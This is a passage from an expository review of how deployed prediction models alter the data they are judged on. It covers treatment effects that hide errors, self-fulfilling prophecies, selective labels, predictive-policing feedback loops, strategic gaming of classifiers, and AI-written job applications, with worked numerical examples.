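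The error in precision equals the error in the treatment effect multiplied by the number of extra treatments per alert, here 500/1,000. Ansari and colleagues conclude that this error almost disappears when a model cannot increase the number of treatments, as in a full intensive care unit where alerts only change who gets a bed. This holds only if the estimated effect is equally wrong before and after deployment, which is less certain when the model changes which patients receive treatment.

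The correction also assumes that the model influences care only through its alerts. Suppose the absence of an alert reassures doctors, so they treat fewer of those patients, who then have 150 events instead of 100. Even with the correct CE, now −0.015, the formulas would give a precision of 35% and a sensitivity of 70%. *Just Trial Once* (2025) relies on a similar assumption and describes a way to check it in a trial with a control group that doesn't use the model. Patients for whom the model would raise no alert should have the same outcomes in both groups. In two of the four scenarios that Ansari and colleagues simulated, clinicians treated patients without an alert less often, but the estimates still closely tracked the true values, so the correction may tolerate some departure from the assumption. The correction currently covers only yes-or-no outcomes and a single prediction per patient.

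Analysts can also use the gap between predicted and observed outcomes to estimate a treatment's effect instead of the model's error. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (2025) describes fitting a model to patients from before a new treatment, predicting how current patients would have fared without it, and taking the difference from their actual outcomes as the treatment's effect. In the example above, suppose the model predicted 400 events among the patients with an alert, and the records show 200. The treatment may have averted 200 events, or it may have had no effect and the model overstated risk twofold. The records fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a clinical trial of the treatment, a holdout group for whom the hospital withholds alerts, or one of the causal monitoring designs that Feng, Subbaswamy and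 colleagues (2023) compare in *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms*.

Adding treatment as an input to the model does not usually solve the problem. Sicker patients receive more treatment, so an ordinary model often learns to associate treatment with higher risk. It then raises its predictions for the patients whose risk the treatment has lowered.

### Retraining on averted outcomes

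Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, warn that retraining on data from after deployment can remove useful signals from a model. Suppose the 1,000 patients with an alert all have the same model inputs, and the hospital sends alerts when predicted risk is above 30%. The original model predicts a 40% risk for these patients. A model retrained on the recorded outcomes would predict 20%, so the alerts would stop and the 200 events they had been preventing would occur. Retraining on those outcomes would then restart the alerts. The previous section described the same alternation for institutions that act on a cutoff.

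Davis and colleagues also followed two models in use at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. One predicts readmission, and its ratio of observed to expected readmissions may have started to fall in the last year of the study. They note that a fall could mean either better care or worsening calibration. The other model predicts suicidal thoughts or attempts within 30 days. Its precision dropped from about 5% to 0.7% in February 2021, after the hospital began applying it to a much broader group of patients. Precision calculated separately for the original group was still about 4.5%, so the change in patients explained most of the drop.

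The cause of a model's decline is often less clear. *Validation is not enough* describes a clinical system whose AUC was 0.82 at validation and 0.78 from the seventh month of use onwards. The system had also come to overestimate risk. Prevented outcomes could explain this, but so could a change in the patients or a model that was faulty from the start. *Deployment of machine learning algorithms to predict sepsis*, a review of deployed sepsis models, found that most studies carried out after implementation did not even report how accurate the model was in use. Of the three that did, two found marked declines and one found an improvement.

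### When a harmful model looks accurate

Acting on a prediction can also make it come true. In an example from Fybish and Susnjak, doctors withdraw life-saving treatment because a model predicts a high risk of death. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital that does not offer ECMO, a machine that oxygenates the blood outside the body, to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%. A model predicts a 9% chance for a patient with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not get ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, a retrained model predicts a 0% chance for similar patients. ECMO may have improved in the meantime, but the hospital's data cannot show whether it would now help these patients, because none of them receive it.

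van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, examine what happens to the AUC in such cases. In their main example, a medical centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to reserve the therapy for patients likely to survive for six months, and builds a model that predicts survival from tumour growth. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the therapy. But fast-growing tumours are also the ones that respond to it.

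The table adds illustrative numbers, with 1,000 patients in each group.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Deaths within six months | 800 | 1,000 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The new policy causes 200 additional deaths, all in the group with the worse prognosis. This makes the two groups easier to tell apart, so the AUC rises.

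Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a model that uses one yes-or-no feature to divide patients into two groups. Previously, doctors treated either everyone or no one. Under the new policy, they treat only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome, so treatment changes for one group and stays the same for the other. The AUC rises if the gap between the groups' outcomes widens, but whether that is good or bad depends on which group's treatment changed.

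| Predicted outcome and new policy | Treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desirable, such as survival; treat patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Desirable, such as survival; treat patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack; treat patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Undesirable, such as a heart attack; treat patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

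The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. A successful new treatment for high-risk patients belongs in the last row, where the AUC falls because the treatment brings their risk closer to everyone else's. A hospital that withdrew the model because of its lower AUC would give up a benefit.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a treatment never makes the desired outcome less likely, reserving it for patients with a good prognosis cannot lower the AUC. This is true however well the model ranked patients beforehand, so a model with strong validation results can still lead to harm. In their numerical experiments, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUC by more than 0.1, even without extreme treatment effects.

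The table is reliable only if doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the mix of patients stays the same. The first section showed that AUC can also change because patients become more or less alike, which would make the table misleading. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend the table only for judging past deployments that lacked a proper evaluation. For new models, they prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares patients' outcomes.

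### Calibration before and after deployment

Checking calibration would have revealed a change in the radiotherapy example, since the model predicts 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours but only 30% now survive. However, van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has had no effect on outcomes, so stable calibration is not a sign of success.

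For patients with feature x, let r₀(x) and r₁(x) be the outcome rates before and after deployment, t₀(x) and t₁(x) the shares treated, and e(x) the effect of treatment on the outcome rate. If nothing but treatment changes, then

r₁(x) − r₀(x) = [t₁(x) − t₀(x)] × e(x)

A model that exactly fits the historical data predicts r₀(x). If it is also calibrated after deployment, its prediction equals r₁(x), so the left side is zero. One of the factors on the right must then be zero too, meaning either the group's treatment did not change or the treatment had no effect on the group.

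The biased coin example in the previous section is consistent with this result. Its stable model predicted 72.2%, which was correct after deployment but 2.2 percentage points too high before deployment.

The full proof is in a 2023 preprint of the same title, *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. It requires an exact fit to the historical data and an unchanged mix of patients. It also relies on having only two groups, defined by a yes-or-no feature, each with its own prediction. With more groups, the conclusion can fail. Suppose two of the groups are the same size and both have a predicted risk of 30%. After deployment, the risk falls to 20% in one and rises to 40% in the other. The average is still 30%, so the model remains calibrated, although it has helped one group and harmed the other. A change unrelated to the model can also hide its effect. If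 alerts halve the risk among flagged patients while an epidemic doubles it, the predictions still match the outcomes.

A model's calibration before deployment doesn't show whether the treatment helps or harms. *2-Step Agent* (2026) gives an example in which a patient's expected outcome is x, a known measure of health, plus the treatment effect times the dose. The dose is measured from a reference level, so it can be negative, and higher outcomes are better. The correct prediction is x + 1 if each unit of treatment improves the outcome by 1 and doctors gave an average dose of +1, but it is also x + 1 if each unit worsens the outcome by 1 and the average dose was −1. A doctor who sees only the prediction and misjudges the past dose can therefore conclude that a beneficial treatment is harmful.

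### Selective labels

In the cases so far, an intervention changed the outcome. A decision can also prevent anyone from observing the outcome being predicted. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of recovery after cardiac arrest. If doctors withdraw life support and the patient dies, no one can observe whether the patient would have recovered with continued treatment.

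Researchers use the term selective labels for the problem that arises when past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains it with bail. A court can learn whether released defendants return for trial or commit another crime, but not what detained defendants would have done if released. Medical statisticians had already studied a version of the problem as verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces that work to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, and the machine-learning formulation to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017.

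Selective labels can make a classifier look better than it is. Suppose the classifier flags patients who may already have a disease that only a definitive test can confirm. Of the 10,000 patients in the earlier example, 400 of the 1,000 with an alert have the disease, as do 100 of the other 9,000. If the hospital tests everyone with an alert but only a randomly chosen tenth of the rest, it will find 400 cases in the first group and about 10 in the second. Sensitivity then appears to be 400/410, or 98%, when it is really 80%. Counting each of the 10 cases ten times corrects the error, because only a tenth of that group was tested. If doctors instead choose whom to test based on symptoms that are not in the records, the hospital doesn't know how much weight to give each case.

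Refused borrowers are a harder problem because a lender usually has no outcomes for them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and had approved 1,967 applicants at random, including some it would normally have refused. Of these, 66% defaulted or fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of the 39,579 applicants it had accepted in the usual way. Selection can't explain the whole difference, because even if all 18,047 refused applicants would have defaulted, the rate among accepted and refused applicants together would have been only 58%. The random sample must also differ in some other way, perhaps because the applications came from a different period.

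The random sample let the researchers check estimates of a scoring model's accuracy. When they used only accepted borrowers, the estimated AUC was typically off by 0.12. Giving more weight to accepted borrowers who resembled the wider population did not help; the error was 0.13. A Bayesian method reduced the error to 0.01. It repeatedly assigns outcomes to the refused applicants at random, based on a prior estimate of each applicant's risk, and averages the resulting accuracy figures. The method depends on that prior estimate, but in simulations even poor estimates worked better than ignoring the refused applicants.

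Without such information, an analyst may be able to give only a range. If a lender accepts 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default, the default rate for all 1,000 would be 6% if every refused applicant would have repaid and 46% if none would have. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives ranges for measures of accuracy and fairness when the decision-maker knew things that the records omit. An exact estimate requires assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded features, and that every kind of person had some chance of selection.

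Retraining on accepted cases can make the problem worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an example in which every accepted case has the same input and a positive outcome. Each retraining pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed, because no accepted case provides evidence against a higher value. Depending on that limit, the resulting model can be arbitrarily far from the one that would be stable if all outcomes were visible.

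### Predictive policing

Police records have a similar gap, since officers can discover crimes only where they patrol. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) analysed what happens when such records determine future patrols. It built on a 2016 simulation by Kristian Lum and William Isaac, in which PredPol, a commercial crime-prediction program, repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods in Oakland, California.

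Their model has one officer and two areas. Each day the officer goes to one area, chosen at random in proportion to the crimes on record there. If the officer discovers a crime, it goes on the record and the officer becomes more likely to return to that area. The model is equivalent to a Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random, returns it and sometimes adds another of the same colour.

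When the areas have equal crime rates, the share of patrols settles at a random value that depends on the initial records and early luck. If each area starts with one recorded crime, every long-run division of patrols is equally likely. The system's predictions do not converge to equal rates, however many crimes it records.

When the rates differ even slightly, all patrols eventually go to one area. Suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in area A and an 11% chance in area B. If each area gets half the patrols, B produces 52.4% of the new records on average, which is its correct share. But B gets more patrols because of those records. Once B gets 80% of the patrols, it produces 81.5% of the new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps rising towards 100%.

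Ensign and colleagues repeated the analysis with estimates of drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. One neighbourhood should have received 56.7% of the patrols but ended up with all of them. When they simulated PredPol itself, the patrol shares fluctuated widely between runs and did not settle at the correct value.

Crimes reported by residents weaken the loop, because people can report them regardless of where the police patrol. If reported and discovered crimes carry equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the first Oakland neighbourhood about 60% of the patrols in the long run. That is much closer to the correct share, but the result depends on their assumption that reports match the true crime rate.

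They also propose a correction that changes only the data fed to the program. If an area receives 90% of the patrols, the police leave 90% of the crimes they discover there out of the data, and if it receives 10%, they leave out 10%. If two such areas have equal crime and patrols discover nine crimes in the first and one in the second, each contributes 0.9 crimes on average after the correction. In the simulations, patrol shares then moved towards their correct values. The method is closely related to weighting each discovered crime by the inverse of the chance that police were there to find it, as in the medical testing example.

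*FairSense* (2025) extends the earlier simulations. It models the long-term effects of automated decisions, including a policing feedback loop that can start with a brief rise in crime or a single inaccurate prediction. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that programs such as PredPol predict where police are likely to detect crime more than where crime will happen.

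Residents' reports can also be a biased measure of crime. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites evidence from Kensington that police were more likely to record complaints from middle-class residents than from white working-class residents, and that people in racially mixed communities were less willing to report crimes. If two areas have equal crime but residents of one report it half as often, a program that uses only reported crime will send two thirds of the patrols to the other. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail when records do not follow true crime rates.

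Patrols may also change the amount of crime. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* cites the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt's argument that concentrating police in some areas can suppress crime there while letting it rise elsewhere. In that case, both the population and the records change. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, leaves this effect out and applies the same reporting rate to every neighbourhood. It also warns that in longer simulations, several days of high recorded crime in different neighbourhoods could reverse the direction of the bias.

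## When people change their behaviour to get a better classification

The people being classified can also change the population by altering their inputs or their conduct to get a different classification. This is called strategic adaptation, and the research on it is called strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that selects pupils partly by the number of books in their parents' home. The number predicts success at school, but parents who know the school uses it can fill an attic with books nobody reads.

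### The game between designer and applicant

Hardt and colleagues model the situation as a game with two moves. The designer first publishes a classifier f, which assigns +1 (accept) or −1 (reject) to every possible input. Each person, whose input is x, then chooses the input y that maximises

f(y) − c(x, y)

where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x into y. Going from rejection to acceptance is worth 2, so a rejected person switches to the cheapest accepted input if that costs less than 2, and otherwise does nothing. The designer wants to classify people correctly according to the inputs they started with. The model therefore assumes that changing an input never changes a person's true class.

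Because the designer knows the costs, they can work out how people would respond to each possible classifier and publish the one that makes the fewest errors after people respond. In effect, the designer minimises performative risk, using a distribution map derived from people's costs.

If every input has a price that does not depend on where a person starts, as with books, the best classifier is a cutoff on that price. Everyone less than 2 below the cutoff will pay to reach it, so the designer sets it 2 above the point where they want to separate people. Hardt and colleagues prove that an efficient algorithm can learn a nearly optimal cutoff from labelled examples. They also prove that, for arbitrary costs, even getting close to the best classifier is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for it.

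The researchers tested a classifier designed to account for gaming on 7,076 short reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the reviews were spam. The researchers used 15 features of each review and assigned a cost to changing each one. A spammer who removes a web address or a phone number loses business, so they gave those changes a high cost and gave adding words a tenth of that cost. Simulated spammers then altered their reviews in whatever way benefited them most after costs. The new classifier was more accurate than a linear support vector machine, a standard method that ignores gaming, even when the spammers made only small changes and the researchers had trained the classifier with the wrong costs. Because the gaming was simulated, the experiment is evidence that the method tolerates errors about costs, but not that real spammers respond as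 the model predicts.

### A loan threshold

Suppose a lender gives a loan to everyone with a credit score of 600 or more. Raising a score by 50 points costs exactly what a loan is worth to the borrower, and smaller increases cost proportionally less. Each 50-point band holds 100 people, spread evenly. Of those at 550–599, 60% repay, and of those at 600–649, 80% do. The lender breaks even at 75%, so 600 is a sensible threshold. Assume also that people make the change when the cost equals the gain. (Hardt and colleagues assume the opposite, which here would affect only people exactly 50 points short.)

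Once people know the threshold, everyone in the lower band moves up to 600. Nobody below 550 does, because it would cost more than the loan is worth. If moving up doesn't change whether anyone repays, 60 + 80 = 140 of the 200 people now in the 600–649 band repay. The band's repayment rate has fallen from 80% to 70%, and the lender loses money on it. The lender's own rule has changed the relation between scores and repayment, which makes this a concept shift.

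The newcomers all stop at exactly 600, because a higher score would be harder to get and bring no further benefit. Economists call this clustering on the favourable side of a threshold "bunching". Now 102 people score exactly 600, and about 60% of them repay, while the rate at 601–649 is still 80%. A model refitted to these data would reject people at exactly 600 and would appear to solve the problem. Once it was deployed, nearly all of the newcomers would move to 601.

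The lender can instead raise the threshold to 650. People who start at 600–649 can reach it for no more than the loan is worth, and people who start below 600 cannot. The loans therefore go to the same people who would have received them under the old threshold if nobody had adapted.

The higher threshold burdens borrowers who start at 600–649. They were already qualified for a loan, but now they have to raise their scores by 25.5 points on average, and the effort uses up about half of what the loan is worth to them. For someone who starts at 600, it uses up all of it. The lender loses nothing, and neither do borrowers who start at 650 or above. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, define a classifier's efficiency as its accuracy minus the effort of qualified people. The higher threshold is as accurate as the original rule was before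 anyone adapted, but it is less efficient.

It also works only if everyone faces the same costs. If one group can raise its scores at half the cost, its members can reach 650 from as low as 550, and the lender again accepts people of whom only 60% repay. Braverman and Garg mention university applicants who can afford test preparation or several attempts at an exam. In their theoretical example, two groups are equally qualified but face different costs, and a designer publishes the single fixed classifier with the best overall accuracy. That classifier is less accurate for the smaller group, whether its costs are higher or lower than the larger group's.

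### Gaming and improvement

Gaming changes a person's inputs but not the true outcome, while improvement changes both. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (Alhanouti and Naghizadeh, 2025) compares cheating in an exam, which raises only the mark, with studying, which also increases what the student knows. In the loan example, the 100 people who move up to 600 might have become safer borrowers to different degrees.

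| | Before | Gaming | Partial improvement | Full improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment among the 100 who move | 60% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
| People at 600–649 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Repayment at 600–649 | 80% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| Repayment among all 200 people | 70% | 70% | 80% | 90% |

With partial improvement, borrowers who raise their scores become as likely to repay as the lender's model predicts from their new scores. Only the mix of scores changes, which is a covariate shift, and the model is still correct. Gaming makes a given score a worse sign of repayment without changing the overall repayment rate. With full improvement, a score of 600 becomes a better sign of repayment than it used to be.

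The lender made no loans at 550–599 before people adapted, so it has no earlier repayment rate for all 200 people. It sees only that repayment at 600–649 has dropped from 80% to 70%, which could also result from a recession. Scores bunched just above the threshold suggest that a recession is not the only cause, since a recession would not produce that pattern. But the lender cannot tell from the bunching whether people gamed the score or improved, because people who really pay down their debts may also stop once they qualify.

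Whether people game or improve depends partly on the threshold. In Alhanouti and Naghizadeh's model, improving takes more effort than gaming but tends to raise the score further, and the effect of both is uncertain. For example, suppose that passing an exam is worth 10 hours of effort to a student. Cheating takes 1 hour and adds between 0 and 20 points, all equally likely. Studying takes 4 hours and adds between 20 and 60. A student who is 5 points short does best to cheat, because a 75% chance of passing for 1 hour of effort is worth more than a certain pass for 4. A student who is 15 points short does best to study, and one who is 50 points short does best to do neither.

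If the pass mark rises by 10 points, a student who was 2 points short and would have cheated is now 12 points short and studies instead. A student who was 40 points short and would have studied now gives up. Alhanouti and Naghizadeh find that a firm that anticipates these choices sets a stricter threshold than one that does not, and that more people then choose to improve. The firm sets the stricter threshold only to select better applicants, so the benefit to applicants is a side effect.

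Fairness rules can weaken a disadvantaged group's incentive to improve. In simulations based on credit score statistics, this sometimes happened when a firm equalised decision rates between groups without anticipating that people would adapt. A firm that did anticipate adaptation could meet the same fairness rule and preserve the incentive. These results assume that improvement always makes a person qualified, but studying or paying off debt doesn't guarantee that.

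### Evidence from Colombia and Kenya

Governments often use a household's observable characteristics to decide whether it is poor enough for assistance, which gives households and officials a reason to alter them. In Colombia, Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover (2011) found that poverty scores bunched at the threshold for social programmes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) report in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* that the manipulation followed the disclosure of the scoring rule to local officials and amounted to 7% of the national health and social security budget. Camacho and Conover mention anecdotes of people hiding their assets and families lending each other children. Officials may have made some of the changes themselves, since they were the ones who received the rule.

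Björkegren and colleagues also cite a study by Banerjee and others, in which adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a later survey. Such findings show that people change their inputs, or at least what they report. To measure the loss of accuracy, researchers also need the true outcomes and a comparison group that does not know the rule.

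In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) describe an experiment in Nairobi in which they gave 1,557 people a smartphone app. It imitated the apps of Kenyan digital lenders, which calculate credit scores from how applicants use their phones. The app recorded more than 1,000 indicators, such as the numbers of calls and texts. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants according to what the app predicted about them.

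The researchers first observed normal phone use, then paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, offering, for example, 12 shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. They used the responses to estimate the cost of changing each behaviour. Their model assumes that this cost grows with the square of the change, so that people change a behaviour in proportion to the reward. By their estimates, one cent per text sent would lead a typical participant to send about 29 more texts a week, while one cent per outgoing call would add only about two calls. People at the 90th percentile of ability found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as those at the 10th.

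In the last stage, participants could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as having, for instance, a high income. The researchers randomly assigned two kinds of rule. The standard rule used LASSO, a common regression method that keeps only the most useful inputs. The strategy-robust rule also accounted for how people would respond to it. For income, the standard rule deducted 0.395 cents per text sent and added 0.625 cents per outgoing call. The robust rule cut the deduction to 0.107 cents, because texts are easy to change, but still added 0.542 cents per call. The researchers also randomised whether participants knew only the target or saw the whole formula, along with a calculator for trying out behaviours.

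The table gives the typical error in the payments (the root mean squared error), averaged over all the characteristics the app tried to predict.

| | Normal phone use | Rule kept secret | Rule disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.66 | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Strategy-robust rule | $3.74 | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard rule raised its error by 23%. The robust rule, which anticipates how people respond to disclosure, had an error when disclosed that was 9.3% above that of the secret standard rule, less than half the increase. On normal phone use, the standard rule did slightly better. A developer who compared the two only on data from before deployment would have chosen the one that did worse once people knew how it worked.

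The researchers assigned disclosure at random, so outside events cannot explain the difference between the secret and disclosed versions of the standard rule. Improvement cannot explain it either, because the targets were characteristics such as income and intelligence test performance, which the researchers had already recorded and which a week of extra calls would not change.

The size of the effect is less certain. The 23% has a standard error of 5.9 percentage points. *Training Machine Learning to Anticipate Manipulation*, a draft by Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2023), gave 17% for the standard rule and 6% for the robust one. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules was not statistically significant. Phone use was also a weak predictor, explaining about 3% of the variation in income and intelligence scores, so a lender with better data could lose more or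 less.

### Keeping the rule secret

In Nairobi, keeping the formula secret worked fairly well. When participants saw the formula, about 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour were in the direction it rewarded, though few were individually significant. When they knew only the target, 38% were in the rewarded direction. Those who tried to pass for high earners without seeing the formula seem, if anything, to have sent more texts, which lowered their payments.

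Even when a classifier is kept secret, its details can leak, and Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often infer it from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a Bloomberg report about a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study a digital lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day. Secrecy can also conflict with laws such as the European Union's data protection regulation, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions.

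Secrecy can even make decisions less accurate. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (Geary and Gouk, 2025) summarises work by Ghalme and others, who found that accuracy can drop considerably when people have to guess the classifier. Suppose the lender in the example secretly raises its threshold to 650 while borrowers still believe it is 600. Those at 600–649 see no need to raise their scores, so the lender turns away 100 people, 80 of whom would have repaid. Those at 550–599 pay to reach 600 and are still turned away.

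Firms often combine secrecy with regular retraining, but retraining can fail in the ways described in the section on performative prediction. When Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining with the costs measured in Nairobi, the retrained model came close to the robust rule after about four rounds and then got worse again.

### Randomising the decision

A designer can also make gaming unprofitable by accepting applicants at random, with a probability that rises gradually with their score. In the loan example, each extra point costs 2% of the value of a loan. The probability of acceptance could rise by slightly less than two percentage points per point, from 0% at about 575 to 100% at about 625. No increase in score would then be worth its cost, so applicants would keep their original scores. The lender would accept about one in eight of the people at 550–599 and reject about one in eight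 of those at 600–649. Of the borrowers accepted from these two bands, 77.5% would repay. That is less than the 80% under the 650 threshold, but nobody would have to spend money to raise their score.

Braverman and Garg prove that when people have a single input and the costs meet some simple conditions, the most efficient randomised rule leaves people no reason to change. Geary and Gouk show that the best randomised classifier is never less accurate than the best fixed one, since a fixed classifier is just a randomised one that picks a single rule 100% of the time. The randomised classifier is more accurate if the best fixed classifiers still make errors and people would have to change their behaviour in different ways to game at least two of them, so that they cannot game both at once.

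Under the lottery, two applicants with identical scores can get different decisions, which Braverman and Garg note may be legally unacceptable. They also show that once borrowers have chosen not to adapt, the lender would do better to drop the lottery and accept everyone at 600 or above. Borrowers who expect this will start adapting again, so the lottery works only if the lender can commit to keeping it.

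Braverman and Garg therefore suggest making the inputs noisier, for example by restricting what information institutions may see. An institution can abandon a lottery after the fact, but it cannot use information it never had. In some of their examples, noise raises overall accuracy and makes it equal for groups with different costs of gaming. These examples are theoretical. Without gaming, noise can only reduce accuracy.

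### Using inputs that are harder to change

A lender could also leave out whatever borrowers can easily change, but useful inputs are often easy to change. In Nairobi, the phone's average battery level was among the best predictors of the characteristics the researchers studied, and participants could easily alter it. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) describes a simulation that limited the standard method to the half or the quarter of behaviours that were hardest to change. The resulting rules were harder to game, but some of them predicted less well, and in extreme cases no remaining behaviour was informative enough to use. The robust rule instead gives easily changed inputs less weight, which keeps some of their information.

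An easily changed input can even become more informative if the people the institution is looking for find it easiest to change. For instance, if creditworthy borrowers were better than others at raising their scores, a high score would be a stronger sign of creditworthiness after people adapted than before.

Another option is to choose inputs that cause the outcome, so that the easiest way for people to get a better classification is to actually improve. One example is an exam that students can pass only by learning the subject. But Björkegren and colleagues note that restricting a model to such inputs can make it less accurate, since many good predictors are not causes.

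All of these choices depend on knowing how hard it is for people to change each input, and few institutions can run an experiment to measure this. Björkegren and colleagues tried a cheaper method, asking 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the payments. Their predictions had a correlation of only 0.30 with the difficulty measured in the experiment. Even so, in simulations where the rules were disclosed, a rule based on these predictions was much better than the standard rule at predicting income and about as good at predicting intelligence. The difficulty can also change after it has been measured, as it does when AI tools make adapting nearly effortless.

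## When AI tools change the texts being classified

Language models such as ChatGPT can produce in seconds the kinds of text that institutions use to judge people. Employers who screen applicants by their letters and universities that check essays with AI-text detectors now receive different texts as a result. The arrival of these tools is an exogenous change, since other companies built them. Applicants' use of them is strategic adaptation, which now takes almost no effort.

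### Why a tailored letter was evidence of ability

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence described how a difficult act can reveal a person's ability if able people find it easier. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) applies this idea to job applications. Able workers find it easier to read a job post closely and write a letter that responds to it, so they put in more effort and their letters are better tailored on average. Employers cannot see the effort, so they infer ability from the letter. This inference fails once anyone can get a tailored letter by clicking a button.

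Suppose 100 strong and 100 weak applicants apply, and an employer interviews everyone who sends a tailored letter.

| | Writing is costly | Writing is nearly free |
|---|---|---|
| Strong applicants with a tailored letter | 80 | 95 |
| Weak applicants with a tailored letter | 20 | 85 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 95% |
| Precision | 80% | 53% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 55% |

The employer now interviews more of the strong applicants, but also most of the weak ones. A tailored letter is weaker evidence than it was, which is a concept shift. If the employer knows only whether each letter is tailored, the old rule is still the best available, since interviewing everyone or no one would be right only half the time. The excess error is therefore zero in both columns, and the employer needs another source of information to recover the lost accuracy.

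### Evidence from Freelancer.com

On Freelancer.com, employers post short jobs and freelancers apply with a price and a written proposal. Galdin and Silbert obtained the site's records for about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, which attracted 2.7 million applications. To measure tailoring, they had a language model grade 960,000 proposals from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and about 670,000 from afterwards, using nine criteria. Five concerned the specific job, such as whether the worker had read the post and understood the task, and these counted double. The other four concerned general quality, such as clear English. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no credit on the five job-specific criteria.

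Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chances as much as bidding $26 less, when the average bid was about $149. For jobs posted after late March 2024, the same increase in score was equivalent to bidding $15 less. Scores varied more by then, so the drop does not mean that all proposals looked alike.

Proposals had also stopped predicting how well the work would go. Before ChatGPT, a hired worker whose proposal scored one standard deviation higher was about 5 percentage points more likely to complete the job with a five-star rating. Galdin and Silbert detected no such relationship after ChatGPT's release. The time a worker spent on an application still predicted a five-star rating almost as well as before, but employers cannot see that time and could no longer infer it from the proposal. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool,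 those that took longer tended to score lower. Only hired workers receive ratings, so these results have selective labels. Galdin and Silbert expect this to make the earlier relationship look weaker than it was.

The platform launched its AI tool in April 2023, only for workers on its more expensive membership plans. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) used this restriction to measure the tool's effect. Their data cover 5.8 million applications for programming and marketing jobs between January and September 2023. They measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Their difference-in-differences design compares the change among workers who gained access with the change over the same period among workers who did not, which cancels out anything that affected both groups equally. GPT-4, a more capable model, had come out five weeks earlier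 and may have affected the groups differently, so the design assumes that any such effect had levelled off within a month.

Access to the tool raised tailoring by 0.16 standard deviations on average, and using it raised tailoring by about 1.3. Workers who had written generic letters before gained the most, which narrowed the differences between applicants. Access also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 5.2%, but this estimate was not robust to modest differences in the two groups' underlying trends.

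Cui and colleagues' main result about employers comes from a separate comparison of applications before and after the launch. After the launch, a given increase in tailoring went with a 52% smaller increase in callbacks, although workers had used the tool for only about 17% of applications. The relationship weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest. Some of the rest may have been written with ChatGPT, whose use the platform cannot observe. The relationship also weakened more among employers who had recently hired on the platform (51%) than among those who had not (29%).

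This before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it cannot exclude other causes, but the drop appeared within the first month and affected letters at every level of tailoring. A callback reflects the employer's decision, not the applicant's ability. The 52% measures how far employers stopped relying on tailored letters, and Galdin and Silbert's ratings suggest they had good reason to stop.

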